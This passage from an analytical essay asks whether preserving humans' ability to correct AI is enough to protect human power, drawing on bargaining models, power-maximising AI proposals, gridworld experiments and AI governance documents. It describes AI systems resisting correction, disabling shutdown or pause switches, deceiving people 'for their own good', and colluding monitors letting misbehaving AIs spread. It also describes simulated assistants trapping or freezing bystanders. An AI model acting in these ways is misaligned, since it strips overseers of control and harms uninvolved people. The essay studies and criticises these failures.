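Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that foreign companies had kept much of the oil money for most of that period. They found that oil did hinder democracy after governments in many countries took control of the industry in the 1970s. The dispute continues, but any simple rule has clear exceptions, such as Norway, which was a stable democracy when it discovered large oil fields in 1969 and has remained one. Oil money may do more to keep dictators in power than to bring down established democracies.

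Oil states therefore give Kulveit and colleagues' argument some support but do not make their prediction certain. The comparison might also understate the danger, since even the richest oil state needs human soldiers, police officers and clerks, and AI could replace many of them too.

### A model of leverage

A recent mathematical model makes the idea of dependence more exact. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, asks when people would stay at least as well off as they were before AI, if the AI cared nothing about them. The two sides divide a fixed stock of resources. People have leverage if the AI needs something they supply, or if they can impose costs on it when cooperation breaks down. An uncaring AI will leave them as well off as before only if:

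(1 − θ) + γ > x

θ (theta) is the share of its full output that the AI could produce without people, so 1 − θ is its dependence on them. The loss people can impose, γ (gamma), is also a share of that output. People need a share x of resources to be as well off as before. If AI made resources ten times as productive in human hands, then in Mohseni's main example people would need only a tenth of them, so x would be 0.1. The table uses invented figures.

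| Situation | AI's dependence on people | Cost people can impose | Total leverage | Can people stay as well off as before? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI still needs many workers | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | Possibly |
| AI needs few workers and has outgrown people's threats | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 | No |
| AI needs nobody, but people can halt nearly all of it | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Yes |

Mohseni expects AI to move towards the situation in the middle row. As it becomes more capable, it needs people less, and any fixed amount of damage they can do becomes a smaller share of its output. If its output grows tenfold, a threat that once put 20% of that output at risk puts 2% at risk.

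The model assumes these trends without proving them. One of them does not hold in the veto example, because a switch that halts everything remains a threat however much the AI produces. A defender of the sufficiency claim can therefore point to the bottom row as a case where people have leverage through the switch alone. But the switch gives people little leverage if they depend on the AI for food and are therefore afraid to use the switch. In the model, an AI with nearly all the bargaining power can push people down towards what they would have if cooperation failed.

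Mohseni also treats all AIs as a single bargaining party in most of the results, and assumes that their goals can differ from people's. Mohseni accepts that people would be no worse off if an AI could get everything it wanted without touching what they have. An AI that cared enough about people would look after them even if they had no leverage. The citizens in the veto example may be comfortable for this reason, since the AI governs them well. But the panel exists in case the AI is not as good as it seems, and that is when a panel that could rely only on the AI's goodwill would be least useful.

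In the model, when people value both material goods and the ability to correct AI, better oversight gives an uncaring AI more reason to resist it. The more likely people are to correct the AI, the more it has to care about them before it will accept correction. Suppose the AI has nearly all the bargaining power and is fully achieving its goal, and control makes up a fifth of what people value. On a scale from 0 to 1, the AI's concern for people must be at least 0.5 if full control would give them a 20% chance of correcting it, and at least 0.8 if the chance is 80%.

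Who has the leverage also matters. If an AI depends on computer chips and a small group controls the supply, that group can do well while everyone else loses out. If several groups can supply the same thing, the AI can play them off against one another. A strong bargaining position for the panel would therefore protect the other eight billion people only if the panel used it on their behalf.

### If correction could work with little else

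The best answer to the practical reply is that these dependencies come from how people and institutions work now, and better design might remove many of them.

Airport security systems already insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert and to measure how many they catch. The panel's staff could face planted errors in the same way, which might help with the lapse of attention that Budzyń and colleagues suspect. Green wants agencies to provide evidence that human supervisors can do their job before relying on them. The panel could also have some of the independence of Liechtenstein's princes if it had its own income, power supply and engineers, so that it did not depend on the AI it was meant to check.

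Green's proposal requires democratic approval as well as a well-tested panel. Before an agency may use an algorithm, the public must be able to review and approve the agency's reasons, including its case that an algorithm is suitable for the job at all. The citizens in the veto example have no such power.

AI advisers are a more ambitious remedy. They could inspect the governing AI, explain its decisions, and warn the panel about problems that no human would notice. If people could trust them, the panel would need far less expertise. But if no human can tell a good adviser from a bad one, people have only moved their dependence from one AI to another. Advisers similar to the governing AI may also miss the same problems it does.

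Mohseni also models how such a system could fail. Suppose that well-behaved AIs leave a tenth of their resources to people, while badly behaved ones keep everything and so tend to spread faster. Monitors catch half of the bad ones and take half of their resources. The average penalty of 25% is more than the 10% that bad AIs gain by cheating, so they die out. But if the monitors come from the same population of AIs, fewer of them do their job as bad AIs spread. With these figures, bad AIs take over once they make up more than 60% of the population. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch, though it may be hard to find any that are both independent and capable enough.

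The arrangement would also have to last. If people had a 0.1% chance each year of permanently losing the power to correct AI, the chance of losing it would be about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. A society with many skilled and independent people has more ways to recover from a failure than one that relies on a single panel, which is a strong practical reason to keep more human power than correction seems to need today.

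The practical reply may not give people a reason to keep much more power, or to share it widely. Suppose the panel needed a thousand times as many people as in the veto example, including inspectors, engineers and emergency staff. That would be 100,000 people, or one in every 80,000. Almost everyone else could still lose all their public power. To protect the rest of humanity, the reply would have to show that correction needs most people to take part, and the evidence from doctors, officials and heads of state doesn't come close to showing that. Kulveit and colleagues' argument comes closest, because it concerns what whole populations contribute. But it depends on governments losing interest in people they don't need, which a sufficiently well-designed AI might not do.

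Suppose the remedies work. The advisers are trustworthy, the panel is alert, and the switch will work for as long as anyone needs it. Humans have lost nearly every other kind of power, but the threshold is still met, so the objection applies in full. Someone who opposed child labour only because children do poor work would have no objection left if the children became good at it. Similarly, someone who opposes disempowerment only because it weakens correction has no objection to this world, and anyone who still thinks something is missing needs a different reason.

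The practical reply also makes the protection of human power depend on the state of technology. At present, the reply probably rules out anything like the veto example, since nobody knows how to make a panel with a switch reliable enough. But each improvement in AI oversight would reduce the amount of human power that correction needs. If the threshold were the only standard, proof that AI advisers could be trusted completely would be a great achievement for safety but would also remove much of the reason for letting people govern themselves.

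## Standards that protect agency as well as correction

People who want to govern themselves even when AI advisers are completely trustworthy need a standard that protects more than their ability to correct errors. They could require humans to keep more power than correcting errors seems to take, reserve certain decisions for people, or build AI systems that aim to increase human power. The table compares how these standards and the error-correction threshold apply to the veto example.

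| Standard | What it forbids | Main cost | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare threshold | A panel that can't really detect, stop and reverse serious mistakes | Inspectors, engineers and emergency reserves | It permits everything else |
| Higher floor | Keeping only as much human power as correction seems to need | More work done by people who do it worse than AI | The extra power may all be of one kind |
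| Protected areas | AI making the laws, and perhaps judging cases or running culture | Worse decisions in those areas | Someone has to choose the areas and defend their borders |
| Human power as the AI's aim | AI closing off options that people could have kept | Less comfort or output where these would reduce people's options | The AI may refuse to let people pause it |

### A higher floor

Nobody knows exactly how much power correction needs, so one simple repair is to add a safety margin, as engineers do when they choose a lift cable that can hold several times the heaviest load. Suppose that human power again stands at 100, and that correction could need anything from 5 to 15 units, with every amount equally likely. If people keep 10 units, there is an even chance that they have kept too little, so they need to keep 15 to be sure of having enough.

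A margin is expensive, because people stay skilled only by doing work that AI could do better. Suppose a country carries out a million operations a year, and that five patients in 10,000 die when humans operate but only one in 10,000 when AI does. If humans do a tenth of the operations to stay in practice, 40 more patients die each year than if AI did them all. If humans do a fifth, to be on the safe side, 80 more die. (Simulators could save some of these patients, provided that surgeons who trained mostly on simulators could still operate in an emergency.)

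The margin is a sensible response to the worry that correction depends on people's other powers, but it does little to answer the objection. Raising the floor from 10 to 15 only reduces the power people may give up for a welfare gain of 0.001 from 90 units to 85, because power above the floor still has no weight. As with the hospital reserves, the extra power could also belong entirely to surgeons and engineers. And if research showed that correction needed only 9 to 11 units, people could safely drop from 15 to 11, so the margin would shrink as knowledge improved.

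### Protected areas of human decision

A more direct answer is to reserve some decisions for people even where AI would decide better. Nussbaum's list of ten central capabilities is a good model: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. Nussbaum thinks that a just society must bring every citizen up to a minimum level of each, and that plenty of one cannot make up for too little of another.

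The citizens in the veto example could do well on most of the list. They are healthy and safe, have time for friends and play, and can plan their private lives, which is a large part of practical reason. But control over one's environment includes taking an effective part in the political choices that govern one's life, and voting for a panel that can only block mistakes falls well short of that. It also includes access to work in which people use their own judgement, which the citizens lack because AI runs production. By this standard the arrangement is unacceptable however comfortable they are, and a welfare gain of 0.001 or even 10 would not change that.

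The main drawback is that people will decide some things badly. In the town-planning example, human planners caused two more road deaths a year in a town of 200,000. If a country of 60 million took planning back with the same results, 600 more people would die each year. People could avoid many of these deaths by letting AI set safety standards and keeping the other planning decisions for themselves. But nearly everything about a street affects safety, including its width, its trees and where the school gate opens, so an AI with authority over safety could end up making almost all the planning decisions.

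*Human-controllable AI* instead limits AI's authority by level of risk. AI may make low-risk decisions alone, such as those in basic customer support. For moderate risks, such as removing posts from a website, it proposes decisions under human supervision. For high risks, such as surgery or weapons, it only advises, and humans decide. *Human-controllable AI* also requires that human decisions actually determine what happens, so a doctor who disputes an AI's diagnosis must be able to change it.

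Risk is a poor guide to which decisions matter for agency, though sorting decisions by risk makes sense if the worry is that machines make mistakes. AI could choose every park and song because those choices are low-risk, while humans would keep control of high-risk decisions such as surgery, where their own errors do the most harm. The idea of "meaningful human control" behind this scheme comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where one concern is that a person should be morally responsible for each killing, even if the weapon never errs. But a single officer can take responsibility for a strike, so that concern gives no reason to involve anyone else.

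Someone also has to write the list of protected areas. Heitzig and Potham note that compiling a list of fundamental capabilities is difficult. Sen has declined to endorse a fixed list because he thinks the public should decide its contents through discussion. A majority that can change the list can also give the protected areas away, just as Luxembourg's parliament removed the grand duke's veto by changing the constitution. Making the list permanent would prevent this, but it would let one generation bind all later ones. Germany's constitution does this for a few basic principles, including democracy, which no amendment may remove.

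### Making human power the AI's aim

Heitzig and Potham avoid choosing which abilities matter by having AI increase people's power to reach almost any goal they might have. Their measure of one person's power, I, roughly counts the goals that the person could reach, in bits. To combine everyone's power, they use this formula:

P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + … + 2^(−ξIₙ))

The number ξ (xi) sets how strongly the formula favours the people with the least power. It can be any number above 0, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 1 in an earlier version of the work. With ξ = 1, two people with 10 bits each give 2⁻¹⁰ + 2⁻¹⁰ = 2⁻⁹, so P = 9. If one has 20 bits and the other has none, the sum is just over 1 and P is almost exactly 0, even though the two people have 20 bits in total in both cases.

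Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from conditions they want any such measure to meet. For example, moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must raise P as long as the first stays at least as strong as the second. Adding an all-powerful person to the population must leave P unchanged, so an AI gains nothing by creating a dictator.

The weakest people still have only limited protection. Suppose that everyone has 1 bit and an AI could take one person's last bit to give other people more. Heitzig and Potham prove that no gain to k other people can make up for this loss if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ = 1, this protects the victim against the gains of only one other person, and two others can outweigh the loss if each rises above 2 bits. To protect one person against the combined gains of eight billion others, ξ would have to be about 33. An AI with ξ set that high might oppose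 imprisoning a thief, because no gain to people who already had more power could make up for the prisoner's loss.

The full objective also covers the future, with less weight on later years. If the discount were 1% a year, disempowerment a century from now would count for about 37% as much as disempowerment today, which would leave the grandchildren in the veto example less protected. Heitzig and Potham also have the AI favour high-scoring actions without always taking the highest-scoring one, because they expect any measure of power to miss something important.

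An AI with this aim would often behave like a considerate assistant. It would ask for confirmation before carrying out an order, because people sometimes give the wrong one. For someone who makes a mistake one time in ten, asking once is best under the formula. It raises the chance of the intended result, slightly discounted for delay, from 89% to 96%, and asking a second time would lower it a little. The AI would also keep menus short, since people choose badly from long ones. If someone would pick the option they wanted about 60% of the time from a menu of six, six is about the best number to offer. But the AI would choose which six, which would give it a good deal of influence over the outcome.

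In the veto example, such an AI would have a reason to teach people skills and keep options open for them, which the threshold does not require. But it might not give them back their legislature, because the aggregate counts only the power of individuals, and one vote adds almost nothing to one person's options. With ξ = 1, giving everyone one extra yes-or-no choice in private life raises P by a full bit, which could more than offset abolishing elections. Designers who also counted the power of groups would have to decide which groups to include and how much weight to give a town's power relative to its residents'.

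### Power that people can spend

An AI that aimed to increase human power might never let people use that power. For example, if an AI managed your savings and wanted you to have as many options as possible, it would refuse every purchase, because each one uses up some options. Your balance would grow until you died, but you wouldn't really have gained power, because you could never spend the money.

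One remedy is to measure what people could achieve if they pursued various goals. Savings that the AI would never release don't help with any goal, so they add nothing to the score. Heitzig and Potham's measure works this way, because a person's chance of reaching a goal depends on how the AI would respond. By the same reasoning, a right to take back town planning counts as power only if the AI would let people use it, whether or not they ever do.

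The remedy also requires the AI to imagine people with goals they do not have, which can be hard to make sense of. If everyone suddenly valued paperclips more than love, a sensible AI might suspect an illness instead of helping them make paperclips. A very persuasive AI could also get around the remedy by making people want nothing except more power, so that they would never ask for a purchase it would have to refuse.

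### When the AI refuses to stop

Heitzig and Potham concede that their AI would sometimes refuse to let people destroy or even pause it. Destroying the AI would permanently end its help, so in their model it usually disables the destroy button. It normally leaves the pause button working, unless people seem too likely to press either button or would lose too much power while the AI was paused.

The last exception matters most in the veto example. Its citizens depend on AI for food, medicine and electricity, so a pause would deprive them of many options. An AI designed to protect human power would therefore have a strong reason to disable the panel's switch, and could take away the one power that the threshold guarantees.

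Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume a small chance that it will start acting at random or working to reduce human power. It would then have a reason to make people less dependent on it, for example by keeping human doctors in practice. That should make pausing the AI less harmful, and so make the AI more willing to allow it. Designers could also require a working switch as a separate rule. But part of the appeal of Heitzig and Potham's proposal is that safe behaviour should follow from a single aim, and adding a separate rule would mean accepting that it does not always do so.

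Heitzig and Potham's AI might also deceive people for their own good. Suppose everyone in a town would join a flood-defence scheme if they expected their neighbours to join. The AI could start the scheme by falsely telling each person that the others had already signed up. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising any gap between what people believe about one another and what the AI believes about them.

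The AI could also gain more power than it gave people. If it did research that only it could understand, people would benefit from some of the results while the AI benefited from all of them. Heitzig and Potham think it is debatable whether this is a problem when people gain power as well. Republican philosophers such as Pettit would probably consider it a problem, since a growing gap in power can leave people with less control over the AI even as their own options increase.

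Heitzig and Potham defend their proposal by pointing out that these side effects occur only when they increase total human power, so it is unclear whether they are bad. This defence works only if the formula measures everything that matters about power. Someone who thinks the deceived townspeople have lost something will take the example as evidence that it does not. Heitzig and Potham also want independent researchers to look for ways the whole approach could fail. The measure could be used more cautiously as a limit, so that an AI could pursue other aims as long as human power did not fall below its present level. Heitzig and Potham warn that such a limit may be impossible to satisfy.

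### Helping one person at another's expense

Heitzig and Potham's formula includes everyone, but a personal AI assistant usually serves one user. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied how this affects a bystander. They simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on a grid of 25 squares with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walked towards a goal and got a new one after reaching it. Some assistants learned to increase the user's power, which Yang and colleagues measured by how much the user's moves affected what happened over the next three steps. Others learned to guess the user's goal and help with it.

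The researchers then checked whether the bystander had less power than with an assistant that acted at random. They tested 100 layouts for each set of abilities.

| What the assistant could do | Bystander lost power when the assistant aimed to increase the user's power | Bystander lost power when the assistant aimed to help with the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% of layouts | 49% |
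| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

None of the assistants set out to harm the bystander. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the run. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. An assistant that could freeze the bystander did so whenever the bystander moved near the user. Yang and colleagues think the assistants that helped with the user's goal treated the bystander as a nuisance. Those that increased the user's power already expected the bystander to move at random, which gave them less reason to interfere.

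Yang and colleagues tested an assistant that aimed to increase the power of both the user and a bystander. They used 106 layouts where serving only the user had reduced the bystander's power. The bystander gained power in 52% of them, with no significant effect in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. The researchers gave both people equal weight and note that no weighting is obviously correct.

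These simulated people followed fixed strategies and could not complain or switch the assistant off, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how often real assistants harm bystanders. But the experiments show that an AI can empower the people it serves while unintentionally disempowering others. In the veto example, the panel's 100 members could be the users and the other eight billion people the bystanders. An AI that helped the panel inspect and halt it could satisfy the threshold and still take options away from everyone else.

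### Does anyone hold the bare threshold?

Published endorsements of the bare threshold are hard to find. AI companies publish rules for how their models should behave, and European law requires human control over some AI systems. Many of the reasons these documents give for control concern mistakes and harm, but most of them also protect people's choices separately. They tend to protect private choices more clearly than a community's power to govern itself.

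Anthropic's case for human oversight is mostly about correction. In its summary of Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks its models not to undermine this oversight "during the current phase of development", which suggests that people may need less of it later. If Anthropic protected human power in no other way, the objection would apply in full once that phase ended.

The January 2026 text also protects autonomy. Anthropic wants Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives, and usually to favor their autonomy when a legal activity would endanger only them. It also wants Claude to support people's agency, partly because this helps spread power through society, and to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately.

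These provisions would not clearly rule out the veto example. Its citizens still run their private lives, and voters could have handed over power lawfully, without anyone seizing it. Anthropic also urges great caution about giving AIs important powers that people could not take back, but the panel can supposedly take them back there. The constitution is also limited in scope, because Anthropic wrote it for its general-access models and some of its specialised models do not fully fit it.

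OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for models to use good judgement "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) reports that the new version includes a principle that models should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them. Human agency is a separate value, one of five that organise the document. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes it as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

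OpenAI also has a reason for human control that does not depend on AI making mistakes. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* defended having models follow instructions on the grounds that "we value human autonomy and intellectual freedom". If OpenAI trained models to obey only instructions it thought good for society, it would be settling moral questions for everyone.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) came closer to protecting self-government. It ruled out using the company's models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes. An AI that replaced a legislature could erode that participation without making any mistakes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, but complained that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give no guidance on hard cases.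 A user's request that an AI make all their decisions would be a hard case, because agreeing follows the user's intent but refusing might protect their agency.

According to THE Journal, Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and requires models to accept shutdown. The autonomy in that ranking is the model's, so the ranking doesn't by itself protect people's autonomy.

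Rules for a model's behaviour can't settle how much work people give it. Limiting that would take laws about which decisions people must keep.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the closest match to the bare threshold. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can notice problems, override or reverse the output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The aim is to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". Fundamental rights in the EU include voting in local and European elections, so an AI that abolished those elections would violate a right even if it governed perfectly. Under the Act's preamble, which is not binding on its own, AI may support judges, but the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity".

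The Act entered into force in August 2024, and Article 14 was originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people the "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the article to list the conditions under which automated decisions are lawful.

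The right in Article 22 of the GDPR goes beyond error correction because it applies even when the decision is correct, as when a flawless algorithm refuses someone a loan. But it does little for the applicant's own agency, because the decision passes from a machine to a bank employee. Green's work on human oversight suggests that the employee may approve whatever the machine recommends.

As an exception, a company may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract or if the person explicitly consents, though the person can still ask for a human to step in and can contest the result. A law can also authorise automated decisions if it includes suitable safeguards. In the veto example, AI writes the laws, so it could authorise its own decisions, and the panel could object only if it counted that law as a mistake.
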